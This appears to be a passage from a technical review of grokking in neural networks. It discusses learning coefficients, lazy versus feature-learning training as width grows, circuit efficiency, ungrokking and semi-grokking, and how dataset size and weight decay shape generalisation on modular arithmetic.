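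The constant also connects this theory with circuit efficiency, because it is the difference in half the squared weight norm. Under a fixed prior, the norm's contribution to the free energy doesn't grow with the number of examples. But weight decay of fixed strength α adds a penalty to the average loss, so it contributes n times that penalty to the free energy, which eventually outgrows λ log n. By this reasoning, weight norm should determine which of two equally accurate circuits the network uses when weight decay is strong, and the LLC should determine it when weight decay is very weak. With α = 0.00001 and 1,000 examples, a difference of 100 in squared norm changes the free energy by 0.5, while a difference of 1 in the coefficient changes it by 6.9.

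Chen and colleagues then trained the same network by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small random batch of examples. The loss fell in stages, with plateaus at the values of the known solutions, and the estimated coefficient rose at each drop. Like the posterior, training moved from simple solutions with high loss to complex ones with low loss. But they did not see training move from the pentagon to the hexagon, although they used 1,000 examples, well past the point where the posterior had switched. They suggest that this move may be very unlikely at any given step.

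They propose a weaker connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which says that every transition seen in training corresponds to some transition in the posterior, but not the reverse. Their analysis supports this for most of the transitions they observed and is inconclusive for two. Grokking fits the hypothesis poorly. At equal training loss, a move to a solution with a lower coefficient is not a crossing in n, because the posterior gives that solution more weight both before and after the move.

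### What the formulas say about width

Cullen and colleagues derive learning coefficients for networks of any width on addition modulo p. Their network has one hidden layer of K units, which square their inputs, and no biases. Each of the two numbers is one-hot encoded, so the network has 2p inputs, and it has p outputs. The loss is the squared error.

Their value for memorising assumes that the first layer stays at its random starting values while only the output weights learn, as happens approximately in the lazy regime. Each hidden unit then has p trainable weights, and the coefficient is at most

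λ = (p/2) × K

The paper gives this as an upper bound and p(2p − 1)/2 as the lower bound. For this task, the upper bound is the exact value as long as K is below the number of training examples. The squared units can produce every possible pattern over the input pairs, so the outputs of K random units are almost certainly independent.

For the generalising network at the end of training, all the weights count. Each unit has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights. Multiplying the incoming weights by some number and dividing the outgoing ones by its square has no effect, so 3p − 1 directions remain and the coefficient is

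λ = K(3p − 1)/2

With p = 53 and K = 1,024, a size that Cullen and colleagues also trained, the formulas give learning coefficients of 27,136 for the memorising solution and 80,896 for the generalising one. Taken at face value, the generalising solution is about three times as complex. This is the opposite of their account of grokking, in which the network moves from a memorising solution to a generalising one with a lower coefficient.

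The paper does qualify the larger number. Cullen and colleagues call it a generic reference value, which holds if all K units are active, distinct and in general position, meaning that no special relations hold between their weights. If the trained network effectively uses only K_eff distinct units, K_eff replaces K in the formula. The generalising solution is then simpler than the memorising value when

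K_eff < K × p/(3p − 1)

which is just over a third of K, or 343 units out of 1,024. Cullen and colleagues do not measure K_eff, so the formulas allow their account without establishing it.

The two numbers are also not directly comparable. The proof for the memorising solution, in the paper's appendix, varies only the output weights. The formulas differ by a factor of about three almost entirely because the other one counts three times as many weights. If the memorising network's first layer were also free to vary, the generic formula would apply to both solutions and give the same value. If anything, the memorising network is more likely to be in general position, because its first layer is nearly random.

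The generic value is also too high for this task. It assumes that the data can distinguish any two quadratic functions of the inputs. An example in the appendix confirms this for inputs spread over a sphere, but the zeros and ones of modular addition cannot distinguish all such functions, because two entries that stand for different values of the same number are never both one. With 40% of the table as training data, the network has about 1,123 examples with 53 outputs each, or roughly 59,500 numbers to fit. A coefficient found by counting directions cannot exceed half of that, about 29,800. Even the whole table would allow only about 74,400. On the training data, both solutions have the same upper limit, which is not far above the memorising value. A generalising solution can have a clearly lower coefficient only if its structure leaves extra freedom in the weights.

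Whether width produces a crossover depends on how K_eff grows with K. If the generalising circuit needed a fixed 100 units at any width, its coefficient would stay flat while the memorising circuit's rose, and by these formulas the two would cross near K = 298. Cullen and colleagues found instead that the final coefficient rose in proportion to width, although networks of every width they tried generalised. They conclude that a wide network does not simply contain the narrow network's solution plus redundant units. If K_eff is always the same fraction of K, both coefficients grow in proportion to width, so the solution that is simpler in a narrow network is also simpler in a wide one, and the LLC would give no crossover capacity for this task.

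The measurements support linear growth better than any particular value. Changing the estimation settings for a single trained network changed the estimate by orders of magnitude, so Cullen and colleagues keep the settings fixed and interpret only the trends. We therefore cannot tell from such estimates whether the true coefficient is nearer 27,000 or 81,000.

A low coefficient does not guarantee generalisation either. Lakkapragada mentions a sine-wave regression task in which a wide ReLU network that memorised had a lower coefficient than a small model, built from sines and cosines, that generalised. The two models had different architectures, so they were not competing circuits within one network, but the comparison shows that extra width can give a memorising solution enough freedom in its parameters to count as simple by this measure.

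### From the posterior to gradient descent

The posterior assigns probability across all of weight space, whereas gradient descent follows one path from one starting point. Gradient descent can therefore stay in a region with little posterior probability if a barrier of higher loss surrounds that region. Levine calls it a central open question whether the theory's geometry predicts which solution gradient descent reaches.

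Under certain conditions, the random error from using small batches makes stochastic gradient descent behave approximately like sampling from a modified posterior. Cullen and colleagues list the conditions, which include small steps, batches much smaller than the dataset, and noise that is about equally strong in every direction and nearly constant across parameter values. The amount of randomness is roughly proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. If each step uses the full dataset, this randomness disappears, and this particular reason to expect solutions with more slack no longer applies. Even where the approximation holds, it describes where training would settle after a very long time, and a network may finish training long before then.

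Lakkapragada tested whether free energy can predict how long a switch takes. He trained 500 networks on addition mod 53, of which 168 grokked. He then compared the change in free energy with the logarithm of the time from memorising to generalising. The relationship was in the expected direction but weak. In 60 runs of the toy model of superposition, even the direction depended on how he identified the transitions, and he judged that result inconclusive.

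Wang and Murfet offer more direct evidence that the coefficient matters in ordinary training. They trained transformers to classify strings of brackets, using data on which two rules give the same answers. One rule checks that the brackets nest properly, and the other only that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. They calculated how each training example affects the coefficient of each solution, then changed the data to raise the coefficient of the unwanted one. After retraining, the proportion of networks using each rule shifted in the predicted direction. Wang and Murfet still describe the match between the posterior and gradient descent as a hypothesis. They also changed the data rather than the network's width, so their result doesn't show whether a change in coefficient caused by width would have the same effect.

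## Theory: lazy and feature-learning training as networks get wider

Weight cost and the learning coefficient both describe solutions that a network could reach. Width can also affect how gradient descent reaches them, because it changes how far each weight moves during training. If the weights in the hidden layers barely move, the network must build its answers from the random features it started with, so a circuit that needs other features never forms, even if its weight cost would be low.

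### A calculation on one hidden layer

Take a network with N hidden units:

f(x) = (1/N^c) × sum of a_i φ(w_i · x) over all units

Here φ is the activation function, w_i holds unit i's incoming weights, and a_i is its outgoing weight. All weights start at random values of around 1. The exponent c sets how quickly the output shrinks as the network widens.

Suppose training has to change the output by about 1. Moving one unit's weights by a small amount δ changes the output by about δ/N^c. Gradient descent moves all N units in directions that help, so their effects add up to N^(1 − c) × δ. Setting this equal to 1 gives

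δ = N^(c − 1)

With c = 1/2, each weight moves by about 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 units and 0.01 for 10,000. With c = 1, each weight moves by about 1 at any width.

Moving the weights also has a second-order effect of about δ²/N^c per unit, which adds up over all units to N^(1 − c) × δ², or δ. With c = 1/2, this effect vanishes as the network widens, and the output becomes a linear function of the weights, though not of the inputs. The network is then equivalent to a kernel machine, which predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to each training example. The similarity measure, the neural tangent kernel, compares how the outputs on two inputs respond to small changes in the weights, and in this limit it stays at its starting value. Simon and colleagues trace this limit to Jacot and colleagues (2018) and the name "lazy" to Chizat and colleagues (2019).

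With c = 1, known as mean-field scaling, training changes the features even in an infinitely wide network. Such a network initially outputs zero because the random contributions cancel. Yang and Hu's maximal-update parametrisation, or μP, extends this scaling to deep networks by setting each layer's initial weights and learning rate according to width. For shallow networks, μP amounts to mean-field scaling (*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, 2026).

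The effect of extra width therefore depends on how the experimenter scales the initialisation and the learning rate. If the output is written as (α/N) × the sum, the same calculation gives δ = 1/α. The 1/√N scaling is the case α = √N, so widening a network from 100 to 10,000 units under that scaling affects its features as much as raising α from 10 to 100. Two experimenters using different scalings could widen the same network on the same task, and one would find that its features change less during training while the other would see no such effect.

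Simon and colleagues illustrate the effect of α by training a network of 200 ReLU units to imitate a three-unit network. With α = 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the smaller network's three weight directions. With α = 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

Unequal layers can have the same effect. *Position: Solve Layerwise Linear Models First* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) explains that in a two-layer linear network, the gradient on each layer is proportional to the size of the other layer's weights. If one layer starts with much larger weights, only the other layer learns, and training is nearly linear. An experiment that changes the relative size of the layers' weights along with the width may therefore change the training regime too.

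### Grokking as a late change of regime

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that a network groks when it first fits its training data lazily and only later changes its features. Their main example is a regression task that they can analyse exactly:

f(x) = (α/N) × sum of φ(w_i · x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h²

y(x) = ½(β · x)²

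The target y depends on a single direction β in the D-dimensional input space. The initial kernel treats all directions alike, so it needs on the order of D² examples to learn a quadratic function, and more when ε is small. A network that turns its weights towards β needs only on the order of D examples. With D = 100, and ignoring constants, that is 10,000 examples versus 100. If the number of training examples is between these two figures, a network can fit them lazily without generalising, then generalise later if it learns features.

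Kumar and colleagues trained this model by plain gradient descent without weight decay. Held-out loss rose at first because the initial kernel favours linear functions, so the network began by fitting a linear function to the quadratic target. After 1,000 to 2,000 epochs the weights began to align with β, and held-out loss fell. Raising α lengthened the delay, and a small enough α removed it. Lowering ε also lengthened the delay but improved the final result, because the network could no longer rely on its initial features.

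For other tasks they measure how well the initial kernel suits the labels by the kernel-task alignment,

yᵀK₀y / (‖K₀‖ × ‖y‖²)

where K₀ is the table of initial similarities between examples and y is the list of labels. The alignment is high when examples that the kernel treats as similar have similar labels. To test its effect, Kumar and colleagues replaced the labels with eigenvectors of the kernel, which are patterns ranked by how easily the kernel learns them. The network generalised at once on the first pattern, grokked on the 70th and never generalised on the 100th.

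They also saw grokking without weight decay on addition mod 23, in a network with 100 hidden units whose weight norm rose during training. The training set held 90% of the 529 pairs, leaving only 53 for testing. Their experiment on the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues is more persuasive, because changing α alone could remove or lengthen the delay. None of these experiments measures how the delay changes with width, so those that vary α support a prediction about width only through the calculation above.

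Delayed generalization is not enough to show that a network has left the lazy regime. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that ridge regression, a linear model whose features never change, can grok. Gning and Dohmatob attribute the delay in their model to fast fitting and slow learning of the core feature, and they do not equate these phases with a transition in the neural tangent kernel. However, *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) reports that infinitely wide networks with frozen features do not grok on modular arithmetic.

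It is also unclear how much of the lazy-to-rich explanation has been proved. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) credits Lyu and colleagues with proving that networks with large initial weights and small weight decay move sharply from the kernel regime to the rich regime. But *To Grok Grokking* lists a complete proof of grokking through this transition as an open problem.

### What frozen features cannot do on modular addition

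In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that kernel methods of the relevant kind need to see a constant fraction of all p² pairs to learn addition mod p. With fewer pairs, the expected squared error of these methods over the whole table is at least half that of a model that always outputs zero.

The proof uses the fact that the numbers are arbitrary symbols. The addition table is exactly as hard for a network with independent random starting weights to learn as any table made by shuffling its rows, columns and answers. This is also true of a lazy network, so to do well on addition it would have to do well on average across all the shuffled tables. But its predictions are combinations of functions that the kernel fixes in advance, one set for each training example. These combinations can approximate so many tables only if the number of training examples is comparable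 to the number of table entries.

Networks that learn features need far fewer examples. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that about p^(5/3) examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, if the network fits its training data with close to the largest possible margin relative to its largest weight. As a fraction of the table, this number shrinks as p^(−1/3), so it halves when p grows eightfold, while the fraction that a kernel method needs stays the same.

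This theorem gives a lower bound on squared error, but a network can have a large squared error and still give its highest score to the right answer. Mohamadi and colleagues leave open whether kernel methods must also have low accuracy, a question that matters for grokking.

Width determines whether a lazy network can memorise. In a version of the task where the network's input is a, b and a candidate answer c, the kernel can fit any labels once the width exceeds roughly n/p, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples. A network with fewer than n/(3p) units, which is 100 units when p = 100 and n = 30,000, has fewer weights than training examples, so it cannot fit some sets of labels. A wide network can memorise without changing its features, which is a reason to expect it to memorise first.

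Measurements of the kernel support this order of events. In Mohamadi and colleagues' two-layer networks, the kernel barely changed before the network fitted its training data and changed drastically afterwards. Starting from smaller weights reduced the delay, and sometimes removed it, because the weights then had to grow and leave the kernel regime before they could fit the data. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) instead assumes that rich features are already present when memorisation ends, and attributes the remaining delay to a further rotation of the weights. That may hold in other set-ups, but it does not match these measurements.

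### Two theories with an explicit width

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derive a threshold at which features appear. They study networks that train with added noise and weight decay until they reach equilibrium, where the weights follow a Bayesian posterior. In one model the target is a linear function of a single direction plus a small cubic term. What matters is the overlap between each hidden unit's weights and that direction, and the theory combines the training settings into one number:

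u = n²σ_a² / (σ⁴ d N)

Here n is the number of examples, d the input dimension, N the width and σ² the noise strength. Before any data are used, the outgoing weights have variance σ_a²/N. Below u ≈ 30.2, the overlaps of all units scatter around zero. At this threshold, some units jump to an overlap near 1 or −1 while the rest stay scattered around zero.

The main experiment had n = 3,000, d = 150, N = 700 and σ_a² = 8/700. With these values, the formula gives a threshold at σ² = 0.18, which is where Rubin and colleagues saw the network begin to learn the cubic term. They estimate that a kernel with fixed features would need about 500,000 examples to learn the term.

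Width enters only through u. If N doubles and the other quantities stay fixed, u halves, and a network at the threshold falls back to the phase without learned features. It then needs 1.41 times as many examples to return. This gives a crossover capacity, a width at which the most probable state under the posterior changes, but here the wider network loses its features. If σ_a² also follows the rule σ_a² = 8/N as the network widens, doubling N divides u by four instead of two. Rubin and colleagues also give a joint scaling of width, input dimension, noise, data and σ_a² that leaves u unchanged, so extra width under that scaling does not move the network across the threshold.

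The experiments vary the noise rather than the width, so they do not test the predicted dependence on N. Individual units switch abruptly, but the network's output changes more gradually as the share of switched units grows. In a second model, on modular addition, the error falls by 30% over the range where switched and unswitched units coexist. The theory replaces sums over training examples with averages over all inputs, which removes the difference between training and held-out performance. It therefore explains more about when features form than about the delay between memorising and generalising.

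Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, follows training itself. In his two-layer networks, the output layer first fits the data using random hidden features. The gradient that then reaches the hidden layer is proportional to

η / ((K c₁ + η)(n c₂ + η))

where η is the weight decay, K the width, n the number of examples, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. When η is small, doubling the width halves this signal, and removing weight decay eliminates it. On addition mod 71, with 2,048 hidden units and 2,016 training examples, networks grokked with η = 0.0002 and did not grok with η = 0.

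This seems to conflict with Kumar and colleagues' network, which grokked mod 23 without weight decay, but the difference in capacity may explain why. Tian's network had more hidden units than training examples, so its output layer could fit the data almost exactly, leaving almost no error for the hidden layer to correct. Kumar and colleagues' network had 6,900 weights and about 10,900 target values to fit, so lazy training could not remove all the error. Gning and Dohmatob's model shows the same dependence on whether the network can memorise completely. If this explanation is right, grokking requires weight decay only above some width.

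Simulations in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also show that the threshold for feature learning changes with width. The change was small when width grew in proportion to the input dimension.

### Features that stay the same across widths

Well-scaled networks give the strongest evidence that extra width need not change the mechanism. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained image and language models of many widths under μP, mostly on data that never repeated. Beyond a certain width, the networks agreed in their losses, their outputs on individual test examples, and their internal representations, including the attention matrices of transformers.

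The width needed for consistent behavior depended on the task. Networks needed about 128 channels for a pass through five million small images and about 512 for ImageNet, while a language model trained on Wikitext-103 needed a width of around 4,000. On the harder tasks, narrow networks matched wide ones early in training and then fell behind. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks did not close the gap, so the narrow networks were systematically worse, not just noisier. Vyas and colleagues did not find the same consistency in networks with the scaling that leads to the lazy limit.

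These results apply poorly to grokking, where a network trains on a small dataset for thousands of passes. When Vyas and colleagues trained networks repeatedly on the same 200,000 images, training performance no longer converged as width grew, although held-out performance did. When half the labels were random, some groups of narrow networks outperformed groups of wider ones. Similar attention matrices are also weaker evidence of a shared algorithm than an identified circuit would be, since two algorithms might share much of their attention pattern.

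The mean-field picture suggests another explanation for why the learning coefficient grew with width in the experiments by Cullen and colleagues. In this picture, each hidden unit is like an independent draw from one distribution of features, so doubling the width doubles the number of draws. The learning coefficient could then double while the network's features and algorithm stayed the same.

Most practitioners use standard parametrisation rather than either of the two scalings in the calculation above. It draws each layer's initial weights with a variance inversely proportional to the layer's number of inputs, and uses one learning rate for the whole network, tuned at each size. In infinite-width theory, training is stable only if this learning rate falls as 1/N, and features then stay fixed during training. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* suggests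 that real networks still learn features because their width is finite and their steps are larger than the theory allows.

In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) tested finite-width explanations and found them insufficient. They attribute the difference to the loss function. Large steps make the logits of a wide network grow without limit, which destabilises training with squared error. Under cross-entropy, only the probabilities feed back into training, and these stay between 0 and 1. The learning rate can then fall as slowly as 1/√N as the width N grows, and hidden layers keep learning features at any width. A network 16 times as wide would need its learning rate cut by a factor of 4 instead of 16. In their experiments, the best learning rates often fell about this slowly.

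| Training recipe | Features as width grows |
|---|---|
| 1/√N output scaling | Freeze |
| Standard, learning rate falling as 1/N | Freeze |
| Standard, cross-entropy, learning rate falling as 1/√N | Keep changing in hidden layers |
| Mean-field or μP | Keep changing |

Language-model pre-training uses cross-entropy and tuned learning rates, so it probably falls in the feature-learning regime. Fine-tuning may be lazy, since Simon and colleagues cite evidence that it is close to linear. Small networks trained with squared error are the most likely to become lazy as they widen. Haas and colleagues' theorem requires at least two hidden layers, so it does not cover the one-hidden-layer networks in most of the theory above.

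The table assumes stochastic gradient descent. Adam, the optimiser in many grokking experiments, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. A unit with N inputs can change by about N times the learning rate if the weight changes line up with the inputs, as Haas and colleagues observed. Widening a transformer without lowering Adam's learning rate may therefore push it further into feature learning.

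### Comparison with circuit efficiency

The lazy-to-rich account and Varma and colleagues' efficiency account of grokking both predict that memorising comes first, that large initial weights lengthen the delay and that a network with too little data keeps memorising. The lazy-to-rich account also explains why the generalising circuit grows slowly, which the efficiency account takes as given. But laziness cannot explain why a network ends up with one circuit rather than another when both need learned features, as the clock and the pizza presumably do.

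The efficiency and lazy-to-rich accounts differ on the effects of output scale and width. Multiplying the output by α lowers the weight norm that both circuits need by the same factor, provided that their outputs scale with their weights in the same way. This should not affect which circuit is more efficient, yet it can create or remove the delay before generalisation. Under 1/√N scaling, the lazy-to-rich account predicts that a wider network takes longer to generalise and that an infinitely wide one never does on a task like modular addition. The efficiency account gives no reason to expect this, because extra width cannot raise the minimum weight norm that a circuit needs.

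The effect of width on the weight size a circuit needs depends on how one measures weight size. Mohamadi and colleagues construct a network of 8p units that solves modular addition with no weight above 1. Its output is cubic in the weights, so eight copies with all weights halved together compute the same function. This halves the largest weight but doubles the squared weight norm. Mohamadi and colleagues cite results that link Adam with weight decay to a limit on the largest weight. If that link holds in practice, weight-size curves based on the norm may be wrong for many of the networks in grokking experiments.

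In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing the accounts against each other. They trained one-block transformers on addition mod 117, using 20% of the pairs, and repeatedly rescaled the weights to keep their norm roughly constant. These networks generalised quickly and consistently, whereas networks whose norm could change needed strong weight decay to do so. Lyle and colleagues conclude that weight decay helps mainly by raising the effective learning rate, which is the size of each step relative to the weights. In a related experiment, raising the learning rate to 0.01 after several hundred thousand steps made a network grok, while raising it to 0.001 changed few features and did not lead to grokking.

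The result did not hold for every architecture. When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalisation, which rescales the activations inside the network, the constant-norm networks generalised only when weight decay also shrank the scale parameters of the normalisation layers. Changing features is therefore not sufficient for generalisation, and the size of some weights matters in its own right. Generalisation at a constant norm is also compatible with the efficiency account, as it was in Truong and colleagues' fixed-norm networks.

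A more direct test would be to widen a network under both 1/√N scaling and μP, with weight decay adjusted so that equivalent networks have the same penalty. A crossover caused by lazy training should disappear under μP, while one caused by the weight penalty should remain. None of the experiments above makes this comparison.

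## Experiments that change the amount of training data

If memorising requires larger weights as the dataset grows and generalising does not, an experimenter can move a network past the point where the two require equally large weights by changing only the amount of training data. Varma and colleagues did this with a one-layer transformer of width 128, with four attention heads and 512 feed-forward units. The network learned addition mod 113, which has 12,769 possible input pairs, and every training step used the whole training set.

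### Measuring one circuit at a time

A network's weight norm includes the weights of all its circuits, so measuring how much norm one circuit uses requires a network that contains little else. Varma and colleagues trained networks on random labels to isolate memorisation, and assumed that the whole final norm served it. They isolated generalisation by training on large datasets, and checked that over 95% of the size of the logits came from the rotation algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found.

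The rotation algorithm scores a candidate answer c by adding terms of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) for a few whole-number frequencies k, and every term is largest at the right answer. A full list of the network's logits has 113³ entries, about 1.4 million, but this algorithm can produce only combinations of 56 fixed patterns, one per frequency. Varma and colleagues projected the logits onto the space these patterns span, which they call the trigonometric subspace, and compared the size of the projection with the size of the full set of logits.

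The check is strong for a network trained on part of the table, because a lookup table that held half the pairs and gave zeros elsewhere would reach only 71%. But a complete lookup table is almost exactly a combination of the 56 patterns, so the check is weak for a network trained on every pair. For those networks, experiments that remove training data give better evidence.

Varma and colleagues varied the weight decay, the dataset size and the random seed, then grouped the networks by the size of the correct logit. As the theory predicts, the memorising networks within each group needed a larger weight norm as the dataset grew, while the norm of the generalising networks stayed flat.

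Results varied a great deal between seeds, however. Some memorising networks were more efficient than generalising ones. Among the generalising networks, the link between norm and logit size is visible only in runs that share a seed and a dataset size. Varma and colleagues suspect that different starting weights lead to different sets of frequencies, some more efficient than others. Each circuit therefore has a range of efficiencies, and the critical dataset size varies from run to run.

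Memorising real sums may also take fewer resources than experiments with random labels suggest. Since a + b = b + a, a network can store one answer for both orders, and Varma and colleagues mention that some memorising circuits do this. A network can't do this with random labels. Storing fewer answers could move the crossing to a larger dataset, but memorising would still take more resources as the dataset grows.

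### Ungrokking

The theory also predicts that a network that already generalises can return to memorising. If the experimenter cuts the dataset below the critical size, the memorising circuit becomes more efficient than the generalising one, and further training should replace the generalising circuit with the memorising one. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. To test this, they trained networks on the full table, then continued training on subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs, with ten seeds at each of seven sizes.

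On the smallest subsets, accuracy on the removed pairs fell from 100% to almost zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. On larger subsets the networks kept generalising, with a sharp transition between the two outcomes. Varma and colleagues repeated the sweep with several strengths of weight decay and got nearly the same curve of final accuracy against dataset size each time.

The experimenters added nothing new, so this was not the forgetting that often occurs when neural networks train on new tasks. If the networks were simply losing stored answers that they no longer practised, they would have lost them on every subset, but they kept them when the subset was large enough. The experiment also separates a circuit's efficiency from how quickly it forms. The generalising circuit was already in place, so its slow formation cannot explain why the network stopped using it.

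Varma and colleagues ran the same test on nine other tasks in modular arithmetic and the composition of permutations, training for 100,000 further steps. Accuracy fell in many tasks, often to nearly zero. The threshold was independent of weight decay in most of the tasks. The exceptions might involve circuits whose penalties scale differently with their weights, as in Gning and Dohmatob's model, or runs that had not settled after 100,000 steps.

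### Semi-grokking

Near the critical dataset size, a network that starts from random weights might end with either circuit or a mixture of both. A mixture should produce semi-grokking, a late rise in held-out accuracy that stops well short of 100%. The theory allows semi-grokking but does not require it. Semi-grokking is also hard to observe, because grokking times rise faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks, and accuracy changes steeply with the balance between the circuits.

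Because the critical dataset size also varies by seed, Varma and colleagues relied on chance to produce some runs in which the competing circuits were evenly matched. They trained ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050, slightly above their estimate of the typical critical size. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly showed semi-grokking at the end of training. In the example they present, held-out accuracy settled at 83%.

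Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. One network, with 1,532 training pairs, reached about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Its weight norm then dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suggest that training had reached a more efficient generalising circuit, and guess that many of the semi-grokking runs would also have generalised fully with more time. Six runs that might still have been changing are weak evidence for a stable mixture of circuits.

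The ungrokking runs are better evidence. At intermediate dataset sizes they also ended at middling accuracy, which rose smoothly with the amount of data among networks of similar weight norm. The ratio between the two circuits' correct logits, estimated by projection, rose steadily over six orders of magnitude. This estimate is crude, because both circuits favour the same answers on the training pairs, so the projection attributes some of the memorising circuit's output to the other circuit. Still, the runs with middling accuracy do not fit a strict winner-takes-all rule, which would produce a jump in each run.

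### The same data, different outcomes

A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs ended at roughly 70% accuracy, while ungrokking networks ended at the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 pairs. Between these sizes, the circuit a network uses may depend on its training history as well as on how efficient each circuit is. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification.

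Networks starting from the generalising circuit also always finished with a lower training loss than networks starting from random weights. Training from scratch had therefore not reached the best available solution. This suggests that experiments from scratch overestimate the amount of data at which the competing circuits are equally efficient, and that the ungrokking threshold is closer to it.

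Other training choices also affect whether a network generalises. In Tian's two-layer networks, a small learning rate made the generalising solution more likely near the boundary, and a large one made it less likely. Singh and colleagues trained networks on 20% of the table for addition and subtraction mod 107. Students given extra information from a grokked teacher generalised, whereas networks without a teacher failed to do so even after 30,000 iterations.

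Singh and colleagues put the ordinary threshold at about 25% of the table. Varma and colleagues trained a network on 1,532 pairs, only 12% of a similar table, and it generalised after 18 million epochs. A threshold measured in short runs may therefore be the point below which grokking takes longer than the experiment lasted.

### Does weight decay move the boundary?

Run length also matters for a result that seems to contradict the ungrokking experiments. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers of width 128 on addition modulo each of 13 primes from 53 to 251, with ten training fractions and 50 seeds per combination. They measured how strongly the network's internal activations concentrated in five directions. As the prime grew, the change from diffuse to concentrated activations became sharper, and it still occurred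 when the training set held about 39% of the addition table. In a finer sweep, with primes up to 397, the change occurred near 42%.

Bi and colleagues used a weight decay of 1.0 in those sweeps. They also mapped the outcomes for p = 113 over training fraction and weight decay, and the boundary of the grokking region shifted with weight decay. Under Varma and colleagues' theory, the critical dataset size should not shift with weight decay.

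The two boundaries probably mark different things. Bi and colleagues trained networks from random weights for at most 40,000 steps. For p = 113, 39% of the table is about 4,980 pairs, roughly five times the training set size at which ungrokking networks ended at middling accuracy. Their boundary therefore seems to mark where a network learns the rule within 40,000 steps. Differences in architecture may also explain part of the gap.

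A fitted law shows how far such a boundary could move. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* reports 384 training configurations on modular addition and division, in networks with two hidden layers and no attention. Its fit for the time to generalise is

time ∝ (training fraction)^(−2.04) × (weight decay)^(−0.64)

with the other settings fixed. Holding the time at the experimenter's limit gives

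boundary fraction ∝ (weight decay)^(−0.31)

Under the power-law fit, cutting weight decay tenfold would double the fraction of the table a network needs, even if the dataset size at which the competing circuits are equally efficient did not change. Doubling the length of training would lower the required fraction by 29%. These figures are rough because the fit leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained and a power law cannot hold where grokking times rise faster than exponentially.

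The same work conjectures that below a weight decay of about 1.0 the memorising solution becomes stable, so more training would not help. Its runs ended at 150,000 steps, which is too short to distinguish a stable solution from one that the network leaves slowly.

*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) found a similar threshold with the data fixed at half the table for p = 97. Networks rarely grokked when weight decay was below about 0.016. Above the threshold, the time to grok fell from 1,090 epochs at a weight decay of 0.1 to 83 epochs at 2.0. Verma treats the threshold as specific to the length of training. At a weight decay of 10, all the attention heads collapsed to the same pattern and the networks learned neither circuit properly. Independence from weight decay can therefore hold only over the range where a network can still learn the task.

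Repeating Bi and colleagues' map with networks that already generalise would test the conflict directly. If the boundary still moved with weight decay after long training, the theory would need a different estimate of how much capacity at least one of the circuits uses.

### Which examples the network sees

The number of examples does not fully describe the training data. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, kept half of the addition table mod 97 for training but always put (a, b) and (b, a) on the same side of the split. (The lead author is Yongding Tian, not the Yuandong Tian of the two-layer theory.) Held-out accuracy stayed low with ten seeds and 150,000 epochs, although the same network grokked on a random half. They then varied how many of the mirrored pairs stayed on the same side. Coverage in the table below is the share of unordered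 pairs that appear in training in at least one order.

| Training share | Mirrored pairs on the same side | Coverage | Clear grokking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | about half (random) | 0.64 | No |
| 45% | about half (random) | 0.70 | Yes |
| 50% | 60% | 0.68 | Yes |
| 50% | 70% | 0.65 | No |
| 50% | all | 0.50 | No |

Coverage predicts the outcome better than training set size. Tian and colleagues argue that this is because the second order of a pair adds little information once a network treats both orders alike. The efficiency theory can also accommodate the result. If a memorising circuit stores one answer for both orders, the capacity it needs should grow with the number of unordered pairs rather than the number of examples. However, the networks were trained without weight decay and showed weak internal signs of the rotation algorithm, so some might have generalised eventually.

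Mirrored pairs also make it harder to identify a circuit from held-out accuracy. If a network trained on a random half of the table memorized those pairs and ignored their order, it would answer about half of the held-out pairs correctly without computing any sums. Varma and colleagues' semi-grokking runs trained on at most 16% of the table, so the same shortcut would give at most about 16% accuracy and cannot explain accuracies of 70% or 83%.

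### When more data slows generalisation

More training data can slow generalisation, although data sweeps on modular addition suggest that it always speeds it up. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained small transformers to produce Needleman–Wunsch tables, which score the possible alignments of two DNA strings. They used datasets of 200 to 100,000 examples, and the networks needed the fewest updates to reach high held-out accuracy when the dataset was of intermediate size. They found no comparable slowdown on three-digit multiplication.

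So and colleagues measure training in updates, each of which uses 160 examples. A pass through 100,000 examples takes 625 updates, while a pass through 1,000 takes about six. The larger datasets needed fewer passes, as usual. The result concerns speed under a fixed number of updates and doesn't show which circuit is more efficient in the end.

Researchers attached four random bits to each answer to track memorisation separately. With larger datasets, the networks memorised these bits more slowly and learned the 36-entry table first. The early gap between training accuracy on the table and on the bits roughly matched held-out accuracy. Rule learning and memorisation therefore seem to have contributed to training accuracy on the table at the same time, unlike in grokking.

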